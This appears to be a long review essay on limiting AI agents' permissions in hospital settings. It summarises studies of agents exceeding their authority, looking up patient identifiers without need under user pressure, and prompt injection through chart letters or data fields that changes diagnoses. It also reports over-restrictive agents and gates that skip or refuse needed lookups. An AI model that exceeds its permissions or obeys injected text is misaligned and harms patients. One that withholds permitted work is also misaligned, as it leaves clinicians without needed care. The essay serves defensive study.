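Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system would be fit to block tasks only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of them and at least 90% of its grants, averaged over permission types, were correct. No classifier met both conditions at any setting. The closest attempt used a fixed list to decide one troublesome permission, sending email outside the company. That brought the share of correct grants to 94%, but the system still denied a needed permission in 18% of tasks.

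The evaluation's headline figure looks much better, but it also gives credit for withholding permissions that the tasks needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and calculated how much of the total the system removed, compared with an agent that always holds all 15. Role limits alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, which is good evidence that roles leave a lot of unneeded access in place. The classifier by itself scored 84.2%, and the extra 0.2 points from role limits came entirely from withholding two permissions that the tasks needed.

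The policy rules added nothing to the score while the classifier was working. Noyan then removed the classifier to test the rules as a backup. They cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The rules had applied to everything a department might do, so a task could lose a permission it needed from a forbidden pair even though it never used the other one. Noyan suggests applying the rules during the task instead, when the agent tries to use the second permission. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions, so nearly all of them should get through, but he hasn't tested this.

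The tasks came from departments such as engineering, finance and legal, and none was clinical. The classifiers were trained and tested on tasks from the same departments. With only 100 test tasks, RoBERTa-large's true rate of wrongful denial could plausibly be from 14% to 30%. All the tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation doesn't show what happens when someone words an assignment to get extra permissions.

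A better classifier might not help a hospital much. Permission to read the database made up a quarter of RoBERTa-large's unneeded grants at its best setting, because that one permission covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than improving the model. A hospital permission to read clinical notes would have the same problem, since it covers both physiotherapists' and psychiatrists' notes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which stronger, general-purpose frontier models set permissions before a task. They too withheld access the task needed and granted access it didn't.

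### Looking up identifiers without a reason

*Accessed, never disclosed* directly tests the problem in medicine. The study gave each of its 100 synthetic patients unique fake identifiers, so that software could spot any that appeared in an answer. The agent had one tool for identifiers, such as names, addresses and insurance numbers, and two others for clinical information and laboratory results. Five of the nine tasks, including staging kidney disease and checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as confirming a date of birth, required them.

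In each trial, the model first chose its tools and received the results, then wrote an answer without further lookups. A trial counted as silent access if the model looked up identifiers but included none in its answer.

They varied the policy in the model's instructions across four levels:

- The instructions urged the model to gather everything it could.
- The instructions described an ordinary diagnostic assistant and didn't mention privacy.
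- One sentence told the model to access identifiers only when strictly necessary.
- An institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, designated the identifier tool as restricted.

At every level, the tool's description included a warning that its use was restricted. The researchers worded the requests in seven ways, one plain and six that put pressure on the model, for example through urgency or a claim of authority. Each run had 22,000 trials. They ran three models five times each, with different phrasings, and two expensive models once each, for 374,000 trials in total.

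| Model | Unneeded lookups when urged to gather everything | Unneeded lookups under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.8–96.9% | 1.3–6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The table overstates the policy's effect because the middle column comes from instructions that encouraged lookups. With neither a policy nor encouragement, GPT-5.5's rate was already 0.51%. When instructions didn't encourage lookups, the first three models looked up unneeded identifiers in 0.3–1.3% of plain requests, but in 43–76% of requests where the user applied the most effective kind of pressure.

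Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access occurred when the user tried to override the rules or claimed to have approval. A hospital whose staff make honest requests might therefore see very little such access. But the study didn't test instructions hidden in a chart, which can pressure an agent even when its user is honest.

Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the remaining unneeded lookups left no identifier in the answer. Unneeded lookups had no clear benefit, since answers written after them scored about the same for completeness as the rest when graded by another model, although a second grader often disagreed with the first.

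Under the one-sentence policy, Claude Opus 4.8 never accessed identifiers unnecessarily, but it skipped 15.4% of the lookups it should have made on tasks that needed them. A hospital that measured only unneeded access would have missed this problem. The result comes from a single run, and newer models may behave differently.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that four models exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time on a benchmark of 286 tasks based on real incidents. Benign pressures caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. More reasoning didn't consistently help, but having the agent check with the person who assigned the task sometimes did.

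### What the gates caught and what they blocked

*Accessed, never disclosed* then tested three gates on lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. DeepSeek judged its own requests in the first gate, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them in the second, and a fixed rule allowed or refused them based on the type of task in the third. Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's self-check cut this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates eliminated it.

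The gates also evaluated 3,832 lookups that the tasks did need. The last column of the table applies the gates' error rates to a hypothetical hospital whose agents make 4,000 needed lookups a day.

| Gate | Needed lookups wrongly refused | Refusals per day in the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging itself | 1.253% | About 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.574% | About 23 |
| Fixed rule | 0% | None |

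These results are an upper bound on how well such gates can perform, so a real hospital should expect more refusals. The researchers sorted the tasks by whether they needed identifiers and gave the gates the same criterion. The fixed rule used the label on each task, so it could not misclassify any. In a hospital, someone has to decide whether a referral letter needs the patient's home address, and two sensible people may disagree. The researchers also wrote the labels themselves, without asking clinicians to check them.

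The test of wrongful refusals was narrow too. It covered only two of the seven wordings, neither of which was an attempt to override the policy, and all the lookups came from one model. It also didn't show what an agent does after a refusal, such as whether it tries again in different words.

An agent in the same imaginary hospital would miss 616 needed lookups a day if it skipped 15.4% of them, as Claude Opus 4.8 did under the one-sentence policy. The comparison is rough because the tests differed, but it suggests that badly chosen instructions can block more needed access than a gate does. Skipped lookups are also harder to notice than refusals because the gate has no record of a lookup the agent never requested. A refusal produces an error that someone can count and correct.

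### Identifiers in free-text notes

The study had one tool for identifiers and others for clinical facts, but real records mix the two. An old letter in the heart-failure patient's chart might include her address, her daughter's phone number and the only account of why a doctor once stopped her diuretic. The gate can't give the agent the letter's account of that decision without also revealing the address and phone number.

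A hospital can remove identifiers from the letter before the model receives it. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a system that does this, but it still leaked some identifiers from a set of medical conversations. Removing names and similar details can also make a search up to 35% worse at finding the right passages. The software that removes them has to read the whole letter, though it can be a simple program that runs inside the hospital and keeps no copy.

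Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Candour* that hospitals and companies should stop trying to separate the data, because documents mix sensitive and ordinary facts, the same fact may be fine for one reader and not for another, and nobody can label millions of documents finely enough. Their model instead reads everything and adjusts its answer to the reader's role. An administrator who asks about a patient might learn that the patient needs a follow-up visit, while a physician would also learn the diagnosis and dose. They trained models to do this by rewarding the right amount of detail for each role and penalizing leaks, including paraphrased ones. Across tests on company records and clinical notes, 53–90% of these models' answers disclosed an appropriate amount, compared with 7–51% for other methods.

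They are right that document-level limits are crude, and their method could help when one agent serves staff with different roles, but it doesn't replace limiting what the agent reads. Even at the top of that range, one answer in ten disclosed too much or too little. The method also assumes that something else protects the reader's role from prompt injection. If an injected instruction gets through, an agent that has read everything could disclose any of it. For the letter, a hospital would do better to remove the identifiers it can find, accept that some will remain, and limit the agent to one patient's chart.

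### Emergencies

If the woman collapses an hour before she is due to go home, the team may want her old heart tracings, her allergies, notes from other hospitals and her daughter's phone number. Permissions based on "prepare the discharge" cover only some of this. Tallam's architecture is also designed to fail closed, so an action doesn't go ahead if a required check is unavailable. That is sensible for a discharge summary, but in a resuscitation a broken permission server could keep the agent from reading her allergies.

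*Accessed, never disclosed* recommends a way to override refusals, with a record of who did so and why, because people tend to work around refusals they can't override. The agent shouldn't be able to use the override on its own authority. False urgency was one of the pressures in the study, and a gate that checks only the request can't distinguish a real emergency from an invented one. The signal to allow an override should come from outside the conversation, such as a physician pressing a button in the EHR or the hospital's emergency call system.

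The override can still have limits. It might open the woman's whole chart, but no other patient's, and expire after an hour. It would then expose at most one patient's record, when the staff treating her have good reason to look at all of it.

### The cost of missing a relevant fact

Narrow access can also cause harm in routine care. The agents in *CliniCARE-Bench* have to retrieve the chart piece by piece and reconcile laboratory values and prescriptions with free-text notes, because no single source is complete. An agent that can search only the last 30 days of records would not find the old letter about the earlier reaction.

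A short calculation shows how a hospital might choose. Let p be the probability that the task needs a certain item, M the harm if the agent needs the item and doesn't get it, and E the harm if the agent reads it for nothing. Withholding the item has an expected harm of p × M, and granting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × E. Granting is better when

p > E / (E + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Noyan's threshold of 0.7 for high-risk permissions makes sense only if needless exposure is more than twice as bad as a missed fact. That may be true of a company database, where a denied request usually causes a delay. But if missing the old reaction would be 50 times as bad as reading the letter needlessly, the threshold falls to about 0.02. In that case, the classifier should not have withheld the notes from earlier admissions at a confidence of 0.55.

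Noyan's thresholds depend only on how dangerous it is to grant a permission. In medicine, the most sensitive item can also be the most dangerous one to leave out, such as a lithium prescription when the agent is preparing a diuretic order. The insurance number, however, almost certainly will not affect the dose, so the agent can do without it even at a very low threshold.

Nobody has measured E and M for a hospital, and a classifier's confidence isn't always a reliable probability. A threshold of 0.02 would let in most of the chart, so it only makes sense for items whose absence could seriously hurt the patient. For other items, the software could notify the agent that it has withheld something and let the agent ask the physician. The notice needs careful wording, since "psychiatric notes withheld" reveals that the patient has seen a psychiatrist.

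A hospital can also reduce E itself. If the agent can't send anything outside the hospital, and the software deletes the agent's task history after the discharge, reading an unnecessary letter does less harm. The hospital can then show the agent more of the chart.

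## Limiting actions: tools, credentials, isolation and clinician approval

Before a hospital gives an agent access to more of the chart, it needs to be sure that the agent can't send the chart anywhere. The easiest safeguard to try is a rule in the model's prompt, such as never to email patient data outside the hospital. The model will usually follow the rule, but prompt injection can defeat it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this weakness as structural rather than a fixable bug, because the rule and the chart both reach the model as text.

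Other limits are built into the software and network around the model, so they hold whatever the model outputs. If the agent has no email tool, an injected instruction may still make the model output a request to send an email, but no email goes out.

### Four limits outside the model

Suppose a letter in the heart-failure patient's chart has persuaded the discharge agent to send her medication list to a stranger. Four limits could stop it or reduce the damage:

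1. A tool list names the tools each agent may call, and software refuses any other call. The discharge agent can book appointments, but a call to an email tool fails.
2. A credential proxy is a small separate program that holds the agent's passwords and keys. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. No instruction can make the agent reveal a key it never had.
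3. A sandbox separates the agent from the rest of the computer, which matters if the agent can run commands. Maiti's design uses gVisor, which intercepts every request that the agent's program makes to the operating system. A harmful command can wreck the agent's own workspace but can't reach other agents' files.
4. A network list names the destinations the agent may connect to, such as the EHR and the model's provider. The network blocks and logs everything else.

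These limits slow the agent down very little. According to Maiti, gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20–40% longer, which rarely matters for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Each limit leaves a gap. A tool list controls which tools the agent calls but not what they do, so an outside supplier could change how a permitted tool behaves without triggering a refusal. A proxy hides the key from the agent but uses it on the agent's behalf, so a hijacked agent can still make any request the proxy accepts. The proxy does prevent an attacker from copying the key and using it after the hospital shuts the agent down.

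The network list does not prevent data theft through the services it permits. In Maiti's design, operations agents may connect to the messaging services Slack and Telegram, and research and development agents may connect to GitHub. An agent could send stolen text through any of the three. A hospital that lets its agent use a messaging service would also need to check the recipient of each message.

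### Nine agents at a health-care technology company

Saikat Maiti, vice-president of trust at the health-care technology company Commure, describes in his paper nine agents in the company's production systems. The types of agent he lists do research and development, operations and security auditing, so his evidence comes from a company's internal systems, not from patient care.

On March 11, 2026, an audit of the nine machines that run the agents found four high-severity faults on three of them. One machine had 12 credentials in a start-up file, where any program running on the machine could read them. On that machine and a second one, the permissions on configuration files full of credentials were too loose. A third had a key to the company's AI model service in its start-up file. The company fixed all four faults that day, but medium-severity faults remained open on two of the three machines.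 The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

A credential proxy would prevent this kind of exposure, but the company hadn't yet moved its agents to one. Parts of the paper describe the full design as if it were running, but the section on the machines calls it the "current migration target". The table compares that target with the newest machine setup, dated March 9.

| Limit | Newest set-up | Target |
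|---|---|---|
| Credentials | In files with restricted permissions | In a separate proxy |
| Network | Filtered address look-ups and logs of outgoing traffic | A list of permitted destinations for each agent |
| Isolation | Separate user accounts | A gVisor sandbox |
| Prompt | Written rules against following injected text | The same rules, with labels for senders and untrusted text |

The agents had only part of the prompt layer, which Maiti calls the most brittle of the four, and none of the other three. The company's experience is good evidence that agents' credentials end up in exposed files and that an audit can find them quickly, but it provides very little evidence about how well the four layers work together. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, although the first set-up dates from February 3 and the paper from March.

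The claims about coverage have a similar weakness. Shapira and colleagues documented 11 cases in a two-week test of agents built on the same software, and Maiti matched each case to the layer that should deal with it. He claims coverage of all 11 in his abstract, but in the paper itself he claims only nine, plus one that the design partially addresses and one outside its scope. One of the nine needs no defence because it involves agents helping each other solve a problem, which leaves eight harmful patterns. He didn't run these attacks against the finished design.

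### The audit agent's own access

The auditor was itself an AI agent, named Tony. It could log in to all nine machines to check credentials and file permissions, and it had some control over audit log settings. Maiti calls it the highest-value target in the fleet because anyone who hijacked it would gain access to every machine.

The company restricted Tony's account to managing the fleet and recorded its actions in logs that Tony can't alter or delete. The logs would help investigators afterwards, but they wouldn't stop a hijacked auditor from copying credentials. Maiti suggests having one system look for faults and another, with separate authorization, fix them.

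He also suggests ordinary scanning software, which would probably have been enough here. A short script can search files for keys and check who may read them. Unlike a language model, it can't treat text in those files as an instruction. A hospital might still want a model to interpret unusual findings, but the model could do that from the script's report without logging in to anything.

### Splitting report writing among four agents

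In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Liam Kearns tested narrow access as a defense against attacks on an application that writes medical reports. The patient records were synthetic. The application runs on Mendix's platform, and Kearns works for AuraQ, a Mendix partner. Neither company funded the study.

In the original version, a single agent had every tool, and users could alter the data on its way to the model. Kearns replaced that agent with four. The first decides which of the others are needed for the report and sees no patient data. The second finds the patient's record. The third compares the patient's chest X-ray with a library of reference images and runs an ordinary image classifier. The fourth writes the report. Each agent has its own tool list, and the server now assembles the prompts, where users can't alter them.

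Kearns ran both versions in May and June 2026 with five small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks through the reference library succeeded 31% of the time before the redesign and 10% after it. The success rate of attacks through the patient's data fields fell from 42% to 25%. Altering the request on its way to the server had worked 59% of the time, but the redesign closed that route, so Kearns didn't test it again.

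The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, which suggests that narrow access need not make an agent perform worse. But reports took about 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report.

The benefit depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's aim | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
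| Make an agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through the reference library | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through data fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

None of the disclosures after the redesign included a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the call and the tool list blocked it. Those six calls are the study's clearest evidence that a limit can block an attack even when the model fails to resist it.

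In the last row, the number of successful attacks barely changed, from 23 in 30 attempts to 22. The agent that writes the report has to read what clinicians have entered about the patient. False text in those fields can lead it to report a different diagnosis without any of the extra tools, records or network connections that the redesign withheld. Kearns considers this the most dangerous kind of attack because the altered report looks normal.

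The discharge agent has the same weakness. If a letter in the chart contains a false reason for doubling the diuretic, the agent can propose the wrong dose without exceeding its permissions.

Kearns proposes that ordinary software copy the image classifier's result into the report, so that the model can't change it, and flag any sentence that contradicts it. He hasn't tested this. A hospital could do the same with a potassium result or the dose the physician entered. This method wouldn't help where the only source is a free-text note, because the software has nothing reliable to compare the note with.

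The experiment compares two complete designs, and the original was unusually weak. Of the 43 attacks that succeeded before the redesign and failed after it, the tool lists stopped six, and a filter for suspicious text stopped at most six. Kearns can't attribute the other 31 to any one change. He didn't compare the four agents with one agent that had the same protections, so it's unclear how much splitting the system into four contributed. He ran each attack only once per model, and larger models may resist better. He also scored the results himself and sorted the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes.

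### A clinician's signature before each write

Since a hijacked or mistaken agent can do harm within its permissions, many designs add a person who must approve the result. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, specify this step in more detail than most. They propose six agents that follow a heart or lung patient from before surgery to rehabilitation at home. Each agent has a tool list that can't change while it runs. A write to the patient's record works like this:

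1. The agent packages the proposed entry with its reasoning and the evidence behind it.
2. The software shows the package to a clinician, who approves, rejects or changes it.
3. The clinician signs digitally.
4. A filter outside the model checks for the signature and lets the write go ahead only if it is there.

The same rule covers assigning a bed and starting remote monitoring. The filter checks for a signature, so the model can't write without one, even if it generates an argument that none is needed.

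The paper is inconsistent about which observations need a clinician's signature. One section requires a signature for every observation that an agent writes to the record. Another lets an agent log routine observations without one if it rates its own confidence at 0.75 or higher. With ten patients and an observation of each every five minutes, the stricter rule would require clinicians to sign 2,880 observations a day, far more than they could read properly.

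The looser version is workable, but the limit now depends on the model, because the model produces the confidence score. An agent that is wrong but confident won't ask for help. Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to be overconfident, and plan to calibrate the scores with data from 94 patients before any clinical use. A fixed list of routine observations would avoid the problem, because the software could apply it without relying on the model.

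The paper does not test the design in software or with patients. It presents five scenarios written by hand, with response times estimated from other published figures. It specifies ten tools in full, including only one of the five that need a signature. The paper usefully describes what a hospital would have to build, but it offers no evidence that clinicians would catch mistakes when signing.

A signature also has to come from something the agent can't operate. Many hospitals in the Imprivata survey let agents act under a clinician's identity. If the discharge agent runs under the physician's login, the EHR might accept a call from the agent as her signature. The hospital could prevent this by requiring her badge or a separate confirmation on her own device, and by keeping the signing credential out of the agent's proxy.

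### How well physicians spot wrong answers

Approval helps only if the clinician notices errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed AI answers to 315 cases with medical images, taken from sources such as licensing exams and textbooks. Each case had one answer from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, one from o3 without tools and one from the older GPT-4o. The physicians ranked the answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if it ranked first.

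The agentic version, o3 with tools, was wrong in 205 cases, and physicians trusted it in 49 of them, or 23.9%.

| Agentic answer | Ranked first | Ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 | 5 |
| Wrong | 49 | 156 |

The physicians were good at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they ranked nearly all the right ones first. But the model was wrong so often that about a third of the agentic answers they ranked first were wrong (49 of 154). An approval step can't make a poor agent safe if it misses a quarter of the agent's errors.

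The 23.9% figure doesn't measure how often physicians would sign wrong orders. They had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were bad, and random ranking would have put about a third of the wrong answers first. The physicians weren't treating the patients, and their choices had no consequences. The answers also date from June 2025, and another AI model judged which were correct. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but physicians who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

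Physicians trusted slightly more of the wrong answers from the version of o3 without tools (27.4%), so seeing an agent's tool use didn't make them more likely to trust wrong answers overall. In 119 of the 265 cases where physicians preferred the agent's reasoning, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines.

That preference carries a risk. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined how physicians revised their decisions after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy improved on average, but they were less likely to resist a wrong recommendation when they thought its citations supported it. The discharge agent might cite a genuine guideline on diuretics but apply it to last week's potassium result. To help the physician catch this, the approval screen would need to show the result and its date as well as the guideline's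 name.

### Review fatigue

Approval fatigue can weaken the check further, and the gate itself can cause that fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical gates, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second gate's reviewer is less reliable because of how many actions the gate is set to send.

Requiring approval more often can make orders less safe, which is a reason to reserve approvals for the higher capability tiers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent prepares 1,000 orders a month and gets 20 wrong. A physician who catches 90% of the errors misses two. If she also has to approve thousands of laboratory look-ups, and her catch rate on orders falls to 60%, she misses eight.

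The best recent measurement of this effect comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

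Better code could explain some of this, because the agents received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habituation is more likely, arguing that reviewers who had learned to trust good code would still have inspected it as closely. This argument isn't fully convincing, since good code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The stronger evidence for habituation is that the rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Whatever the cause, most reviews still didn't end in approval.

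There is also evidence of incomplete checking in hospitals, mostly of documents. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, often for discharge summaries. They estimated that they checked 70% of the drafts line by line, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The 70% is self-reported, so the true figure may well be lower.

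In a pilot study of AI-drafted clinic notes, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. Some drafts need no changes, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Draft quality alone is unlikely to explain that range, and specialty and writing style probably account for part of it.

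There is also good evidence that human review works. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians also seem to focus on the content that matters most. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed 200 patient encounters and found that orders (40.0%) and prescriptions (27.3%) were among the content clinicians edited most, compared with 7.2% for language style. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

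A clinician's approval is worth having, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a signature means someone has checked the order. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI note-taking, similarly distinguishes formal responsibility from effective oversight. A physician who signs a note may be accountable for an omission she had little chance of seeing.

### Keeping approval useful

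The approval screen should make it as easy to correct an order as to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A physician has less reason to approve a doubtful dose if she can change it on the approval screen than if she must reject the order and write a new one.

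*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Working without AI some of the time might also preserve reviewers' skills, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns they can lose over time. On a ward, however, a physician who has just rotated in doesn't know the patient and may miss something that the patient's usual doctor would have caught.

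Hospitals can also watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviewers spending less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same. The software would have to measure how long each request was open on the screen rather than how long it waited. In the study of code reviewers, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue. Yu and colleagues also suggest taking a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals by one reviewer.

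None of these signs shows how many errors a reviewer misses. A hospital could measure that directly by occasionally giving the physician a draft order with a known mistake, written for an invented patient so that nothing could reach the pharmacy. If she approved one in four of these drafts, the hospital would have a much better idea of how far to rely on her approval of the agent's other orders.

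## Reducing privileges automatically when an agent misbehaves

A physician who approves an agent's orders sees only the work it submits, not the charts it opened along the way, and it may have opened hundreds by the time someone reads the logs. Several designs therefore let software remove an agent's permissions as soon as its behaviour crosses a set limit. A hospital can also suspend a clinician, but a person makes that decision.

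For the discharge agent, the loop would run like this:

1. **Signal.** The agent asks for another patient's chart, and the gate refuses.
2. **Update.** Software lowers the agent's trust score, a number based on its recorded behaviour.
3. **Threshold.** The software compares the new score with a limit.
4. **Loss.** If the score is below the limit, the agent can no longer create orders or appointments, though it may still read the chart.
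5. **Review.** A person reads the log and decides whether the agent erred, someone attacked it or the alarm was false.
6. **Restoration.** The agent gets its permissions back, all at once or in stages.

Published designs specify the first four steps closely and give much less detail about the last two.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) recommends that health-care platforms log access, detect anomalies and revoke permissions. However, nearly every sign of misbehaviour on a ward also has an innocent explanation.

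| Signal | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls | The agent is following an injected instruction | The gate is too strict |
| Unusually many records opened | It is collecting data it doesn't need | The patient has a long history |
| Clinicians rewrite or reject its drafts | Its work has got worse | A new physician writes differently |
| Text that looks like an injected instruction | Someone is attacking it | A clinic letter cancels earlier advice |
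| A failed test case that the hospital planted | It breaks a rule it should follow | The test case was badly written |

Surapani and colleagues also list a changed prompt or model among the triggers for revocation, though neither is misbehaviour in itself.

The number of records opened is probably a better sign of misbehavior in agents than in staff. A nurse may have good reason to open forty charts on a busy night, but an agent preparing a discharge should need only one. Hospitals already search their access logs for improper use by staff. Xu, Hao and colleagues explain in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* that these systems look for improper access afterwards instead of blocking it, so that staff can open records widely in an emergency. Blocking an agent immediately is easier to justify, because a person can still open the chart.

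Detectors built to monitor staff may not work well on agents. One familiar rule flags employees who open the chart of a patient with the same surname, and an agent working under Dr Smith's login could trigger it whenever it opens the chart of a patient named Smith. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers have rarely tested such detectors on real audit logs or looked closely at adjustable thresholds that would reduce false alarms.

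Physicians' edits need the most care as a sign that an agent is misbehaving, because some physicians rewrite far more of an AI draft than others. An agent's record could get much worse when the rota changes, even if its drafts are as good as before. It would be fairer to compare each physician's edits with their own earlier ones, and to count corrected doses instead of changed words.

Some software combines several signals into one number. The report-writing application in *Why Trust Your Agent?* scores each request before the model processes it:

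risk = 0.65 × semantic score + 0.35 × anomaly score + keyword score, up to a maximum of 1

The keyword score alone can reach 0.6, so an ordinary request that contains several kinds of suspicious wording would be rated fairly risky.

### AgentCap's trust score

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an exact rule for turning signals into lost permissions. AgentCap is software that sits between an agent and its tools and issues a short-lived permission for each call it allows. Every agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which changes after each outcome:

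- After a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t).
- After an anomaly, t becomes t(1 − d).

The recovery rate r is the fraction of the gap between the agent's trust t and 1 that each increase closes, and the decay rate d is the fraction of t that each decrease removes. By default, t starts at 0.8, with r = 0.01 and d = 0.3, so trust falls much faster than it rises.

| Anomalies in a row | Trust | Effect |
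|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | None |
| 1 | 0.560 | None by itself |
| 2 | 0.392 | The agent loses write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | AgentCap revokes everything and isolates the agent |

Individual permissions can require more trust than this. In a sample policy for a bank, a money transfer needs a score of at least 0.8, which is also an agent's starting score. If a hospital required the same score for diuretic orders, a single anomaly would block them.

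That could start a spiral, because AgentCap counts its own refusals as anomalies. Suppose a false alarm lowers the discharge agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The agent then requests the order, AgentCap refuses because the score is too low, and the refusal lowers the score to 0.392. If the agent tries again, its score drops to 0.274 and AgentCap isolates the agent. But the agent receives the reason for each refusal, so it might try something else. A hospital could prevent the spiral by not counting refusals that result only from a low score.

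Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks that contain malicious instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Test and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
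| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run.

These are good results for AgentCap as a whole, but they provide little evidence that the trust score helps. AgentCap also checks the purpose of each call, the source of its arguments and whether the agent holds a dangerous combination of permissions. Any of these checks can stop an attack without the trust score. Five further experiments tested such checks separately, but none isolated the score.

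Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the trust score in 23 settings, changing one number at a time. AgentCap isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the setting (one at d = 0.7, ten at d = 0.1), and granted the one legitimate request in every trial. That request can't have needed a trust score of 0.8, because it succeeded even when the agent started at 0.6. Changing the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05 made no difference, presumably because the anomalies came in a row and left no time to recover. The test confirms that repeated anomalies lead to isolation, but it doesn't show what happens to a well-behaved agent that occasionally sets off a false alarm.

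### How false alarms add up

The calculations here are arithmetic based on AgentCap's default settings, not results from the paper. Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the agent's trust and 1 by 1%. After two anomalies the gap is 0.608, and it has to shrink to 0.2 for the score to return to 0.8:

0.608 × 0.99ⁿ = 0.2

This gives n = 110.6, so the agent needs 111 clean outcomes in a row. Agents averaged 27 calls per task in *PhysicianBench*, and at that rate 111 outcomes would take about four discharges. An agent that only looked up records, at one every two seconds, would reach 111 in under four minutes. A hospital that wants recovery to take at least a week therefore has to include that minimum time in the rule.

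False alarms also hold the score down permanently if they keep coming. Let p be the share of outcomes that the software treats as anomalies. The average gain per outcome is (1 − p) × r × (1 − t), and the average loss is p × d × t. Trust settles where the two are equal:

t = (1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + pd)

| Share of outcomes treated as anomalies | Average trust | Chance of at least one in a 27-call task |
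|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.87 | 13% |
| 1% | 0.77 | 24% |
| 2% | 0.62 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.39 | 75% |

At a 5% rate, false alarms alone would bring the average trust score below the point at which the agent loses write access. At 1%, the average is still too low for any permission that requires 0.8. A gate that wrongly refuses 1.25% of needed lookups, like the self-checking one in *Accessed, never disclosed*, would hold trust at about 0.72 if the agent made only needed lookups. The formula also makes the rule look better than it is because it leaves out isolation, which an agent with a 5% alarm rate would probably reach before its score settled.

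The same rule can be too lenient with an agent that really misbehaves. An agent that opened a stranger's chart once in every 100 calls would average a trust of 0.77 and usually keep its write access, because the 99 clean lookups in between count as much as 99 correct orders would.

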